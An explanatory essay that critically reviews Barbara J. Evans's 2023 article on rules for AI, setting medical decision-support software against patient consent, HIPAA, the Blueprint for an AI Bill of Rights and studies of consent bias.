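# Barbara J. Evans's "Rules for Robots, and Why Medical AI Breaks Them"

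## What does the article argue, and which rules for AI does it test?

*Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023), by Barbara J. Evans, is a law-journal article arguing that no single list of rules can protect people wherever AI is used, and that the rules should fit the setting. Her example is medicine, where the most familiar privacy rule, that nobody may use a person's data without that person's consent, protects patients poorly and may make the software worse for some of them. Evans suggests that every rule for AI, not just the privacy rules, may need tailoring to its context. The idea extends the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that the proper flow of information differs from one social setting to the next.

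Evans holds posts in both law and engineering at the University of Florida. The article appeared in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* on February 16, 2023, four months after the White House released its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is Evans's main target. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the article through CHoRUS, a project that pools hospital data for AI. Evans states that the views are the author's own, and thanks physicians including the project's lead investigator for insights. A project like this is easier to run if hospitals can share records without asking each patient. That is a reason to want good evidence that consent does harm, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

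Many people have tried to write general rules for AI. Evans cites Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's count of 634 "soft law" programs worldwide, which try to protect human interests against AI through rules without legal force. Evans says people prefer short lists of rules because the human mind can weigh perhaps two to five factors at once. This explanation is mostly rhetorical, since Evans cites no study for the number, and the article's argument doesn't need it.

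### What a clinical decision support tool does

The article concerns clinical decision support (CDS) tools, software that recommends diagnoses or treatments to a health professional, who can accept or reject them. In a hypothetical case, Rosa, who is 58, arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with one swollen leg. The tool compares her record with general medical knowledge, some of which comes from journals, practice guidelines and drug labels. In an AI tool, some also comes from patterns that an algorithm has found in its training data, the records of many earlier patients. The tool displays a message that a clot in the lung is likely, with recommendations to order a scan and consider a blood thinner at a dose that suits Rosa's weak kidneys. The doctor decides whether to follow the recommendations, and Rosa may never learn that software played a part.

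The visit also creates a new record, which a developer may later want to use to train the next version of the tool. That would be a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the hospital collected the data for. Most of the privacy argument is about secondary uses.

Evans leaves out consumer apps. If Rosa had typed the same symptoms into a phone app at home, no professional would have reviewed the advice before she acted on it. Software built into a scanner, such as a program that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, does help a professional reach a diagnosis, so it could technically count as CDS. Evans excludes it because a US statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, keeps software that analyzes medical images under the traditional device authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so lawyers tend to discuss it as part of the device.

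The definition also excludes systems that replace the doctor. Evans thought vendors had little incentive to build them, since keeping a doctor involved reduces regulatory scrutiny and gives injured patients' lawyers a well-insured person to sue.

### From Asimov's robots to research ethics

Evans starts with the three laws that robots must follow in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not hurt a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless doing so would break the First Law. And it must preserve itself unless that would break either of the other two.

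Evans sets these beside the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 founding document of American research ethics. Respect for persons came to mean, in practice, asking for informed consent. Beneficence means doing good and avoiding harm. Justice concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

Asimov's First Law, against harm, easily matches the principle of beneficence. The Second is the important one for Evans, who reads a robot that acts only on human orders as one that acts with human consent. Justice barely appears in Asimov, and only when a robot has to judge whether an order would injure somebody. The Third Law is the hardest to match. Evans treats research on existing medical records as the "robot", which must destroy itself rather than act without consent. The example is a 2008 passage in which Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at NIH, writes roughly that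 requiring consent may make a study impossible, or bias it badly enough to compromise its validity, but that neither is in itself a valid ethical reason to do without consent. Evans grants in a footnote that Miller was describing this view and "not necessarily endorsing" it. That is a real weakness in the argument, because Evans quotes nobody else who would give up research rather than do it without consent.

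The mapping seems to be only an analogy, because giving an order is different from giving consent. Consent comes from the person whom an action affects, and it permits something that would otherwise wrong that person. Asimov's robots also take orders from other people. A robot that handed over Rosa's record because an administrator told it to would be obeying a human being without Rosa's consent.

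Asimov's laws also reverse the ranking that Evans criticizes. Evans objects that autonomy came to trump beneficence and justice in research ethics after Belmont, whereas Asimov puts preventing harm first and obedience second. A robot under the First Law might well use Rosa's record over Rosa's objection if that would save another patient. So the three laws are closer to Evans's own position than to the one the article criticizes. The shared history is also doubtful, because Evans traces both sets of principles to the climate of postwar liberalism, but "Runaround" came out in the middle of the war.

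Other scholars doubt that lawmakers should rely on Asimov. De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, point out that the laws fail in Asimov's stories. Goodrum and Goodrum (2024), in *Beyond the Three Laws*, object that Asimov puts the duties on the machine instead of on the humans behind it. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to Evans, who brings in the Belmont principles to move the duties onto people. Evans could also drop Asimov without much loss, since her account of how consent came to dominate research ethics rests on other sources.

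### Rules for the people behind the machines

Two law professors had already rewritten the laws of robotics to govern people instead of robots. Jack Balkin's *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016, published in a law review in 2017) warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions lives inside the program. Balkin's laws therefore apply to the businesses and organizations that use algorithms. Under the first, operators are information fiduciaries who owe duties of care and loyalty to the people whose data they hold, much as a doctor does to a patient. Under the second, businesses that are not fiduciaries still have duties to the general public. Under the third, the central public duty is to avoid being an "algorithmic nuisance", a firm that, like a polluter, uses its computing power to shift the burdens of its activities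 onto other people. None of the three laws requires consent, which is much of their appeal for Evans.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from a 2020 book, Frank Pasquale finds Asimov's laws hard to apply. For example, self-driving cars may prevent many thousands of deaths but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and the First Law doesn't make clear whether the lost jobs count as harm. Pasquale proposes four laws instead. AI should complement professionals, not replace them. It should not "counterfeit humanity". It should not intensify zero-sum arms races. And it must always indicate who created, controls and owns it.

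Evans grades such rules for CDS tools against three problems from a 2020 report on AI in health care by the US Government Accountability Office and the National Academies: protecting privacy, getting access to high-quality data, and reducing bias in the data. The report named six challenges, and Evans leaves the other three, including the limited transparency of AI tools and uncertainty about liability, to a footnote. Pasquale's fourth law, which is about having somebody to hold responsible, might have scored well on those.

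On Evans's three tests, Balkin's first law does best, because it requires whoever holds the data to protect privacy. The two laws about the wider public fit less well. Evans argues that a CDS tool's bad advice cannot harm patients whose care doesn't involve the tool, so its harms, like its benefits, are limited to people with some connection to the software. This is mostly right but too strong, because if a tool leads a doctor to miss tuberculosis, the patient's family may catch it.

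Pasquale's laws mostly don't affect CDS tools, which are already designed to assist professionals. But Evans thinks a doctor violates the spirit of those laws by presenting the software's recommendation as personal judgment without telling the patient. Evans uses the law against arms races more inventively, to argue for including more kinds of patients in training data, because adding one group takes nothing away from another.

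### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The newest list gets the roughest treatment. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), presented it on October 4, 2022 as part of an effort to hold big technology companies accountable. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) contains five protections for people whose rights, opportunities or access to services an automated system could meaningfully affect:

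- **Safe and effective systems:** developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** systems should not treat people worse, without justification, because of race, sex, disability or other protected traits, and developers should use representative data.
- **Data privacy:** protections should come built in, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
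- **Notice and explanation:** people should know that an automated system is in use and how it contributed to an outcome.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix problems.

Evans objects to the privacy item, under which developers "should seek your permission" for the collection, use, access, transfer and deletion of data. Evans reads this as a notice-and-consent scheme, in which an organization tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. Evans paraphrases "should" as "must" and omits a qualifier. Under the full rule, developers should seek permission "in appropriate ways and to the greatest extent possible", and use other privacy safeguards where permission is not possible. The Blueprint also accepts consent as a justification only where people can give it meaningfully,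 which is close to Evans's own worry about asking sick and frightened patients for consent.

Evans also accuses the Blueprint of dismissing context, which seems unfair. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that the right application of the principles "depends significantly on the context" and that automated health diagnostic systems would probably need their own guidance. It offered the principles for cases where existing law, including sector-specific privacy law, does not already give guidance. Evans wants the Blueprint to leave medical privacy law in place, as a privacy bill then before Congress would have done, and the text already comes fairly close to that. The Blueprint also allows exceptions to balance competing public interests, though Evans is right that the passage singles out law enforcement and never mentions health care.

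The detailed guidance attached to the principles supports Evans's argument more. Under it, organizations should seek consent again whenever the use of the data changes. Health data should be used only for functions strictly necessary for health care or required for administration, unless the person consents. People who withdraw consent should also be able to have their data removed from machine learning models derived from it, as far as the law permits. A developer who wanted to train a CDS tool on ten years of old hospital records would therefore face something very like a consent rule, with some exceptions. Evans's most serious objection is that such a rule can work against the Blueprint's own call for representative data.

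Like Evans, panelists in ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) found that the Blueprint lacked a discussion of costs. They praised its protections against discrimination but said it did not address how best to assess the trade-offs of deploying AI, especially against alternatives without it.

The Blueprint was never binding and, according to its legal notice, does not constitute US government policy. It has been a historical document since the change of administration in January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page for it is now part of the archived Biden White House website, where a banner says the content is "frozen in time" and no longer updated. The page carries no notice of repeal, but a text without legal force can lapse without one. The idea of privacy behind the Blueprint's permission rule is decades older and did not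 lapse with it.

### The burden of calling medicine special

Evans admits that arguments for giving medicine its own rules have a poor record. One example is "genetic exceptionalism", the belief that regulators should oversee genetic tests differently from other laboratory tests. It grew out of the work of a federal task force in 1991, when the Human Genome Project was starting and scholars feared that the genome held "toxic knowledge" that would overwhelm ordinary users. As scientists learned more, genetic tests turned out to resemble many other diagnostic tests, and the case for special treatment weakened. Evans concedes that medical AI may be just the latest new thing for scholars hoping to write about something exceptional, so anyone who wants special rules for it should state exactly what warrants them.

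The features that Evans names belong mostly to clinics and hardly at all to algorithms. Doctors and hospitals already owe patients confidentiality. Most people think it important to use the data for purposes such as treating the sick and tracking epidemics. And gaps in the training data can lead to worse care for the patients who are missing from them. Evans's position is easier to defend than that of the genetic exceptionalists because it attaches special rules to a setting and a purpose rather than to a type of information.

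Evans distinguishes medical software from other software by its intended use. A store's software can infer that a customer is pregnant from purchases of scent-free soap and large bags of cotton balls, and a clinic's test can reveal the same fact. The store intends to use that information to sell things and the clinic to treat a patient, so Evans's medical rules would cover only the clinic. The FDA already relies on intended use to decide which products it regulates as drugs or devices, and Evans takes this as a sign that courts and regulators could apply the same test here.

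## Why does Evans reject patient consent as the main protection for medical data?

The idea that researchers should ask before using someone's medical record is only about fifty years old. In the 1970s, American researchers routinely took data from patients' records without asking. According to Evans, the Privacy Protection Study Commission, a federal body created by the Privacy Act of 1974, noted this practice in its 1977 report and recommended that researchers get consent before using records that identify people. The recommendation did not cover ordinary medical care. A year later, another national commission confirmed that researchers still did not usually get consent for studies of existing records.

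A generation of bioethicists took up the recommendation, and the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research, let researchers either remove identifying details or get consent. Legal scholars who studied shops, employers and social media came to favor similar rules for all personal data. In 2000 the law professor Paul Schwartz called control-over-information theory the "leading paradigm" online and off. This theory defines privacy as a person's right to decide, by consenting or refusing, how others use data about them.

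Bioethicists took "respect for persons" to mean respect for separate individuals who choose for themselves. Evans thinks they could have started instead from people's dependence on one another, and from the older meaning of beneficence, a doctor's duty to act as the patient's trusted guardian. But a rule adopted partly by historical accident can still be a good rule, so her argument against consent depends mostly on the practical claim that it protects privacy badly.

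### How much does refusing protect?

In *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25*, a companion article from the same year, Evans imagines a 30-year-old woman called Tommie who enjoys white wine. Tommie refuses to give her records to a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease because she fears a data breach. The study goes ahead without her and finds a strong link between white wine and early cognitive decline. Anyone who sees Tommie drinking white wine at a party can now draw a conclusion about her health. Similarly, one person's genetic test can reveal facts about a relative. Refusing also protects people less as software improves, because an algorithm that works well for everybody also works on those who opted out.

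Evans is right about inferences, but her argument against consent is weaker than she suggests. Tommie feared a breach, and refusing protected her from that, since thieves who broke into the study would find nothing about her. Refusing couldn't stop the study from finding the link with wine, but neither could a duty of confidentiality, because a researcher who guarded every record perfectly would still publish the link. Evans also recommends technical methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can add to what an outsider learns. That doesn't help Tommie either, because her record added nothing. If inferences are the worry, the remedy is probably to limit what employers and insurers may do with them.

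Evans also makes an argument specific to medicine, that people arrive at a hospital ill, in pain and sometimes in a hurry, and would agree to almost any use of data that furthers their care. Unlike someone deciding whether to join a research study, Rosa can't walk away, because she is short of breath in the emergency department. The argument seems clearly right about a form at the admissions desk, but it is weaker for secondary uses, because a developer could write to Rosa six months later, when she is well. Many people wouldn't answer, though, and those who did might differ from the rest.

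People also agree to things they haven't read. Evans cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 97% of Americans recalled consenting to a company's privacy policy, but only 9% said they read the policies they agreed to. In 2017 a Wi-Fi company slipped in a clause requiring 1,000 hours of community service, including cleaning toilets, and people accepted it. Both examples come from commerce, and Evans gives no comparable figures for the rather different case of a consent form that a nurse talks through with a patient. The examples still support the complaint that consent suits companies, which need only a click, while customers must study every policy and avoid careless firms. The companion article compares such consent schemes to the dummy thermostats in some offices, which let workers feel in control of a temperature they can't change.

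Some defenders of consent care less about its practical effects and hold that control over one's health data is part of being a person. Evans answers that using data about a body is different from touching the body, for which consent rules are centuries old. She also argues that theories of surveillance fit shops and governments better than clinics. Those theories hold that constant watching trains people to conform and keeps them from showing different selves to different audiences. But a doctor compares Rosa with other patients to find a safe dose rather than to make her conform, and showing a false self to a doctor usually defeats the purpose of the visit. Evans gives the example of a mother who pretends that her child has cancer.

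That example is too convenient, because patients can have good reasons for hiding things. In *Beyond HIPAA*, a report from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical student called Justin. He doesn't tell the family doctor that he is dating men because he fears the doctor will tell his parents, so he goes for years without a drug that prevents HIV. But his case supports Evans, because Justin needed confidence that the doctor would keep quiet, and that depends on a duty binding the doctor.

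### Duties on whoever holds the data

Medical privacy law mostly works the way Justin needed. It puts few limits on collecting data, since doctors need a lot of it, and restricts what they may pass on. Evans traces this duty-based privacy to Hippocrates, 2,400 years ago. In the US, state courts enforce confidentiality, doctors and nurses who breach it can lose their licenses, and hospitals that breach it can lose their accreditation or their place in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

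Balkin's first law, on information fiduciaries, extends the same idea to other holders of data. Evans uses it to argue that protection should depend on the relationship in which the data arise. But doctors' duties are stricter than those Balkin proposes. Evans notes that Balkin would let a social media company make money from its users' data without breaching its duties. A software vendor that was only an information fiduciary in Balkin's sense might owe Rosa much less than her doctor does.

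The HIPAA Privacy Rule is the main federal law governing how health care providers, insurers and their contractors may use and share patient data. Evans counts 27 legal pathways for using or sharing the data, of which 22 need no consent. The other five are consent itself, the removal of identifying details, and three kinds of disclosure to patients or their representatives. The 22 include tracking epidemics, detecting child abuse, arranging organ transplants and helping the police. For 15 of them, the data holder may share only the minimum necessary for the purpose. The count shows that the rule isn't built around consent, but it doesn't measure how much data is used or shared through each pathway.

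The broadest pathway is for treatment, including the treatment of other people. A hospital may send Rosa's record, even in identifiable form, to a doctor who is treating a stranger with similar symptoms. Evans defends this as a modern version of how family doctors always remembered one patient while treating the next. The safeguard is that only health care providers, who have their own duties of confidentiality, can receive the data.

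Evans points out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many Americans see as a model of strong consent rules, gives health data special protection but allows uses without consent on several grounds, including public health. It also lets member states write their own rules for medical care. A 2021 report for the European Commission described many data flows similar to those HIPAA allows. French and Dutch law, for example, let providers use one patient's data for another if there is a significant medical interest. Evans finds HIPAA stronger in one respect, since US states may only add to its protections, while EU states may go above or below the GDPR's consent standard. These examples show that health systems on both sides of the Atlantic depend on some sharing without consent, but they don't show that European law would let a company train a commercial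 product on patient data without consent.

Protection that relies on duties also depends on whoever writes the exceptions to them. Evans thinks the pathway for disclosures to police clearly limits what a hospital can disclose and why. Geoghegan and colleagues find it far too loose, because a hospital may hand over records without a court order if the request is relevant and specific and anonymous data wouldn't be enough. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) barred most disclosures to police about lawful reproductive care. A federal court in Texas vacated that rule in 2025, and the department, under a new administration, abandoned its appeal. Patients who had counted on the protection had no say in losing it. A right to refuse disclosure might have been more stable, though it probably wouldn't stop a court order.

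AI opens a different gap, because the traditional duties bind doctors and hospitals but not the companies that supply clinical decision support tools. HIPAA has covered hospitals' contractors directly since 2013, but its Privacy Rule relies on other laws for the duty of confidentiality, and those laws mostly concern clinicians. Evans describes how a contractor hired to study a hospital's operations can strip the identifiers from the records, so that HIPAA no longer applies, and then use them to train its own product. HHS's model contract for such firms doesn't limit re-identifying, reusing or sharing the data.

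Evans prefers legal duties to consent because she thinks they protect people better. Her most important concession in the two articles is that these duties don't exist yet for many of the firms that train medical AI. She wants states to create them, but until they do, a patient like Rosa may have neither the duties nor consent to protect her.

### Where medical rules should stop

Evans would apply the medical rules only to medicine and class everything else as "health inferences outside the clinical context" (HIOCCs). These are conclusions about someone's health that a shop, lender, employer or other non-medical actor draws for non-medical purposes. The classification depends on intended use, so a shop's guess that a customer is pregnant is an HIOCC, while a clinic's pregnancy test result is clinical data.

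Yet the content is the same in both cases, and so is the harm if an employer finds out and withdraws a job offer. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, therefore argued in 1994 that health data should be protected according to their content, whoever holds them. Evans replies that how sensitive the data are depends on the setting. A blood type, for example, is innocuous unless it shows that a child's supposed father is not the father.

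A home pregnancy test is harder to classify. Its maker intends it to diagnose, so the result doesn't seem to be an HIOCC, but no clinic takes part, so it isn't clinical data either. Evans raises the example without settling it. Fitness trackers are also hard to classify. Evans lists them as sources of HIOCCs but says HIOCCs are not intended to improve anyone's health, and people buy fitness trackers to improve their health. This way of classifying data works for shops and hospitals, but much less well for consumer health products.

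The line rests on Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". Each social setting has norms about who may share which information with whom, and on what terms, and privacy exists when people share information according to those norms. A bank may ask about your income when you apply for a mortgage, but a stranger at a party shouldn't. The norms make sense given the setting's purposes. Evans reads HIPAA's 27 pathways as a written list of the norms of clinical care.

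Training AI creates a new flow of patient data. Patients may expect a doctor to remember them while treating somebody else, but they probably don't expect a software firm to hold their records. Evans cites surveys in which most people were uncomfortable with researchers using their health information without express consent. If privacy means meeting the expectations of a setting, those surveys count against Evans. One could reply that the ends of medicine justify the flow, but then the justification depends mostly on those ends, and Evans concedes that Nissenbaum's theory is not a moral defense of such balancing.

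Six factors lead Evans to think that consent may matter more for HIOCCs than for clinical data:

| Factor | In clinical care | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Doctors and hospitals owe patients strong duties | Companies usually owe weaker ones |
| Ends served | Treating the sick, protecting public health | Often advertising, lending or hiring |
| Selection bias | Gaps in the data can make care worse for some patients | The stakes are usually lower |
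| Data quality | Law and professional standards encourage accuracy | Guesses from shopping or browsing can be wildly wrong |
| Claims to inferences | Patients have a right to see what their doctors conclude | Companies may have a fair claim to conclusions they worked for |
| Public safety | Society decides collectively, as it does with speed limits | Public safety is often not at stake, so individuals can decide |

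The factors don't all support the same conclusion. On data quality, Evans argues that a right to consent would alert people that a conclusion about them is circulating, so that they could dispute it. But a company's claim to the inferences it draws would seem to let it keep such a conclusion to itself, and people can't easily dispute what they haven't been told. Evans bases that claim on Locke's idea that people own what they have worked on, although the companion article criticizes bioethicists for relying on Locke.

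The public-safety factor rests on a comparison with traffic lights, which nobody thinks need each driver's consent. Evans sees HIPAA as a similar kind of collective consent, because an elected Congress gave a regulator the power to decide. That consent was fairly weak, since Congress passed no privacy law after receiving HHS's recommendations in 1997 and left the department to write the rule, which drew over 52,000 public comments. The 22 pathways also include hospital fundraising and some insurance underwriting, which have little to do with public safety.

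Evans therefore concludes that the case for consent is stronger when the data would serve less important ends, a result she calls counterintuitive. Using someone else's data without asking can be justified to save a patient in immediate danger, but not to send advertisements. Medical research falls in between because its benefits are uncertain and usually take years.

Training a CDS tool looks much more like research than a rescue. So on Evans's scale, the case for training on Rosa's record without consent is weaker than the case for showing it tonight to a doctor with a similar patient. The companion article suggests that states could define training as treatment, which would open the broadest HIPAA pathway, but that definition wouldn't make the benefit quicker or more certain.

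### Consent and intent outside the clinic

Evans's most vivid evidence that consent fails, the Pew figures and the toilet clause, comes from commerce, where Evans would give consent a larger role than in medicine. If hardly anyone reads the policies, a stronger right to refuse a shop's pregnancy score will mostly mean more forms that people click through unread. Evans also wavers on whether consent suits the rest of the economy, at first taking no position and later arguing for more individual control there.

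The two views can fit together if consent protects people poorly but still establishes who is entitled to decide how their data is used. When a shop's purposes are too trivial to justify using the data, it needs the customer's permission, whether or not asking makes the customer any safer. That seems coherent up to a point, but a customer who agrees without reading the terms has hardly decided anything, and still needs some other protection.

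A newer problem with the intent test is that it suits software sold to hospitals for one purpose, while a general chatbot might answer a patient's question about a swollen leg at home, suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, and choose advertisements based on what people ask. Geoghegan and colleagues report that many people already seek medical advice from consumer language models. A regulator could apply the test to each use instead of to the product, so that medical duties would apply to the doctor's conversation but not the patient's. This might work for sharing and advertising. It works less well for training, because once a single model has learned from both conversations, it is hard to say which intention governs what it learned. The FDA has experience judging what a product is for, but that experience is of limited help when a company can truthfully say its product is for everything.

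### Washington's law and EPIC's alternative

Washington State protects health data based on its content, an approach Evans argues against. Its My Health My Data Act became law on April 27, 2023, two months after Evans's article appeared. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, the Act covers information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health, including conclusions that a company draws from non-health data. The shop's pregnancy guess is therefore covered, whatever the shop intends, and a home test result that someone enters in an app should be too. Companies need consent to sell the data or to collect more than their service requires. Consumers can have their data deleted and can sue.

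The Washington Act's definitions are easier to apply to a general chatbot than an intent test, because nobody has to work out what the company intended. They are also broad, and some critics worry that they are vague enough to cover data that have little to do with health. In practice, though, Washington's approach is quite close to Evans's. The Act covers data outside HIPAA, where it relies largely on consent.

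Geoghegan and colleagues admire the Act but call that reliance its primary weakness. They prefer data minimization, under which a company may collect, use and keep only the data it needs to provide what the person asked for. They would also ban the sale of sensitive data. One of their examples is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in 2025 while holding the DNA data of millions of people. Its customers had accepted terms that the company could change on its own, and some had sent in samples as early as 2007, when they could hardly have foreseen what a buyer might do with them.

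Data minimization addresses Evans's critique of consent better than Evans's own approach to HIOCCs does, because its limits apply whether or not anyone reads the privacy policy. But as of January 2026, the US had no general federal privacy law that could require it. Several states, including New York and California, had passed restrictions similar to Washington's ban on using phone locations to track people around health facilities.

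Inside a hospital, data minimization would conflict with what Evans wants. Under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, need depends on the purpose of the disclosure, so a developer with a lawful purpose can receive as many records as the tool requires. Geoghegan and colleagues measure need against the service the patient requested. Rosa came in for treatment, which doesn't require training next year's software. Geoghegan and colleagues would allow the use of health data in AI only with express consent, which restores the permission requirement Evans wants to do without. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much worse the software gets for the patients whose records are missing.

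## Do consent rules make medical AI worse for some patients?

Evans thinks consent rules can make medical AI worse for some patients, and that this is the field's main problem of justice. She first sets aside Balkin's second and third laws, which protect bystanders. Those laws suit cases like a social media company manipulating its users to swing an election, which also harms citizens who don't use the platform. Evans thinks they suit CDS tools badly, because the harms fall on patients treated with the tool and the benefits go mostly to patients who resemble the people in the training data.

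Infectious disease is one exception, and scarce care is probably a bigger one. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and uses a tool to rank the patients who need it. If the tool overrates one patient's need, another patient waits longer. Evans could answer that the tool ranked both, so the patient who waits is still one of the patients it was used on, but that doesn't cover someone who needs the same bed and arrives from a clinic without the tool.

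Evans recognizes that hospitals ration care. She cites a 2014 warning by Glenn Cohen and colleagues that a tool designed to improve the health of a hospital's whole patient population, or to lower its costs, might do so at the expense of individual patients. She proposes transparency, so that patients know whether the software is meant to serve them or the population. That seems worth having, but it doesn't help a patient who doesn't get a bed. Balkin's bystander laws still have some use wherever a tool determines who gets care.

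### Does more inclusive data help everyone?

Pasquale's third law opposes zero-sum arms races, in which one side can gain only what another loses. Evans looked for writing about such contests over training data and found none, which she suggests is because no contest exists. Adding women's records to a tool trained mostly on men's makes it better for women and no worse for men, as long as the new data are as good as the old. She thinks Pasquale's law is a reason to revise consent rules if they keep some patients' records out of the training data.

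Evans gives no source for the claim that nobody loses, and it is too strong as a general statement. It's probably right in many cases. If a clot in the lung looks much the same in women and men, every extra record helps. But if a certain blood level is normal in one group and a warning sign in another, a simple model trained on both may end up with a compromise that works slightly worse for the original group than before.

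Pooling records from several hospitals carries a different risk. If a second hospital treats much sicker patients than the first and uses a different template for its notes, a model trained on both hospitals' records may learn to treat the template as a sign of illness and give bad advice in both places. Evans's condition about data quality doesn't exclude either problem, because the added records could all be accurate. Developers can test for both problems and can often fix them by changing the model. It is therefore reasonable to expect more inclusive data to help everyone, but developers should check this for each tool.

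### Missing records, bad proxies and consent

Evans cites a growing literature finding that clinical decision support tools perform more reliably for white men than for women and other racial groups. Tools built at wealthy academic hospitals also often do worse at the community hospitals where many Americans get their care. In the companion article, Evans says these gaps have several causes and that consent rules can explain only part of them.

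Some people can't get care, so they leave no records for a developer to use, and no privacy rule can change that. Other patients have records, but the software misreads them. For example, if a developer counts a hospital admission as proof of a heart attack, the data will miss heart attacks in women whose doctors blamed stress and sent them home. Evans thinks a good algorithm should be able to detect this kind of biased care. That seems optimistic unless the records also show what happened to those women later.

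Her best-known example of a misreading comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a commercial tool that many large US health systems and insurers used to predict patients' risk. The tool used spending on a person's care to measure how sick they were. Black patients were getting too little care for their illnesses, so their costs were low and the tool rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer's team estimated that correcting the error would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

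Consent had nothing to do with that error, because the Black patients' records were already in the data. Adding more records of the same kind would have reproduced the mistake. The case also limits Evans's claim that nobody loses. Correcting the tool can give everybody a more accurate score, but if the extra-help program has a fixed number of places, it also takes places away from white patients who would otherwise have had them. Those patients lose something, even though they had no fair claim to the places while sicker people went without.

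Requiring consent further limits which existing records can be used. Selection bias is error that arises when the people in a data set differ from the people to whom the results will apply. Consent bias is selection bias that arises because people who agree to share their data differ from those who refuse or are never asked. Evans stresses that being asked is itself a privilege, since much of the research on CDS tools takes place at academic medical centers, and their patients are the ones asked.

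The Common Rule often lets developers use everyone's records without consent if they remove identifying details. Consent is therefore hard to blame for much of the bias in today's tools, which is a difficulty for Evans's argument. Germany makes a similar distinction. Bauch and Frese report that researchers using BeoNet-Halle, a database of outpatient records, routinely extract anonymized data and need patients' consent only for pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name.

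Evans replies that removing details from records also causes harm. Without zip codes, it's harder to notice that a data set leaves out poor neighborhoods. A record that says only "female" hides a transgender woman's possibly higher risk of an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. These are good reasons to want detailed records, but consent rules apply to those records.

### What the consent studies found

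Evans says that researchers have known for over 20 years that people who consent differ medically from people who don't. The studies she cites support that, but the size and direction of the differences vary from study to study.

The lowest refusal rates come from Minnesota, where a state law required patients' general authorization for research on records of care received after January 1, 1997. Jacobsen and colleagues (1999), in *Potential effect of authorization bias on medical record research*, asked a random sample of 2,463 Mayo Clinic patients for this authorization. About 3% refused, or 21% if patients who didn't reply are counted as refusing. Women, people under 60 and people with mental, infectious or reproductive conditions were more likely to refuse. *The impact of requiring patient authorization for use of data* reported similar results for 15,997 patients of a Minnesota community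 practice. Of these, 90.6% agreed and 3.6% refused, and people who came about their mental health were more likely to refuse.

Far fewer people agreed elsewhere. Steven Woolf and colleagues studied an American family practice in 2000. According to *Ethical issues in implementation research*, 67% of patients there let researchers see their records, 25% refused and 8% didn't respond, and the three groups differed in important clinical ways. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that a Canadian stroke registry had spent a quarter of its budget seeking consent and still enrolled only 50.6% of patients. Those who enrolled were much less likely to die than those who didn't, perhaps because the sickest stroke patients were unable to sign a form. The registry then dropped the consent requirement and used de-identified data.

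Buckley, Murphy and colleagues (2007), in *Selection bias resulting from the requirement for prior consent in observational research*, followed 1,609 Irish adults with heart disease. Of the 876 who returned a questionnaire, 574 (65.5%) agreed to take part in further research. People were more likely to agree if they had given up smoking, had their blood pressure and cholesterol under control, or had had a procedure to open a blocked artery. If a tool were trained on their records, patients who were doing well would be overrepresented in its data. But consent wasn't linked to age or socioeconomic status, and the difference between men and women disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The study supports Evans's claim that patients who consent differ medically from those who don't, but gives little support to her claim that they also differ socially.

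Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 patients, of whom 66.9% consented. Those who consented often differed from the rest, but in no consistent direction. Two recent studies show how far apart the results can be:

- **Geneva:** Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, looked at 44,819 hospital patients who received a consent form by mail. Only 23% signed. Compared with people who didn't answer, the signers were older and more often Swiss (64% against 48%), and they were *sicker*, with cancer in 7.6% against 4.2%. Dementia and drug abuse were rarer among them.
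- **Durham, North Carolina:** Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 veterans awaiting a first prostate biopsy, of whom 56% gave written consent to a related study. The men who consented were *healthier*. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of them and in 69% of the others.

Zheng and colleagues estimated that the odds of cancer among the men who consented were 0.41 times the odds among the rest, after adjusting for age, race and test results. That figure looks too low, because it should fall between their separate estimates of 0.78 for Black men and 0.53 for other men. The raw percentages are probably a better guide. The men were also agreeing to a blood draw and a questionnaire, so the study may overstate the effect of asking only for records.

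The Durham study's most important finding is that Black men made up 59% of those who consented and 61% of those who didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Evans relies on surveys in which racial and ethnic minorities expressed more concern about consent, and on a history of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated. But people who express more concern may still consent when asked. Zheng and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 35 cancer trials in which Black patients joined at about the same rate as white patients. They suspect that Black patients are missing from trials mainly because the hospitals that treat them run fewer trials. If so, changing which hospitals contribute data may improve racial balance more than changing the consent rule.

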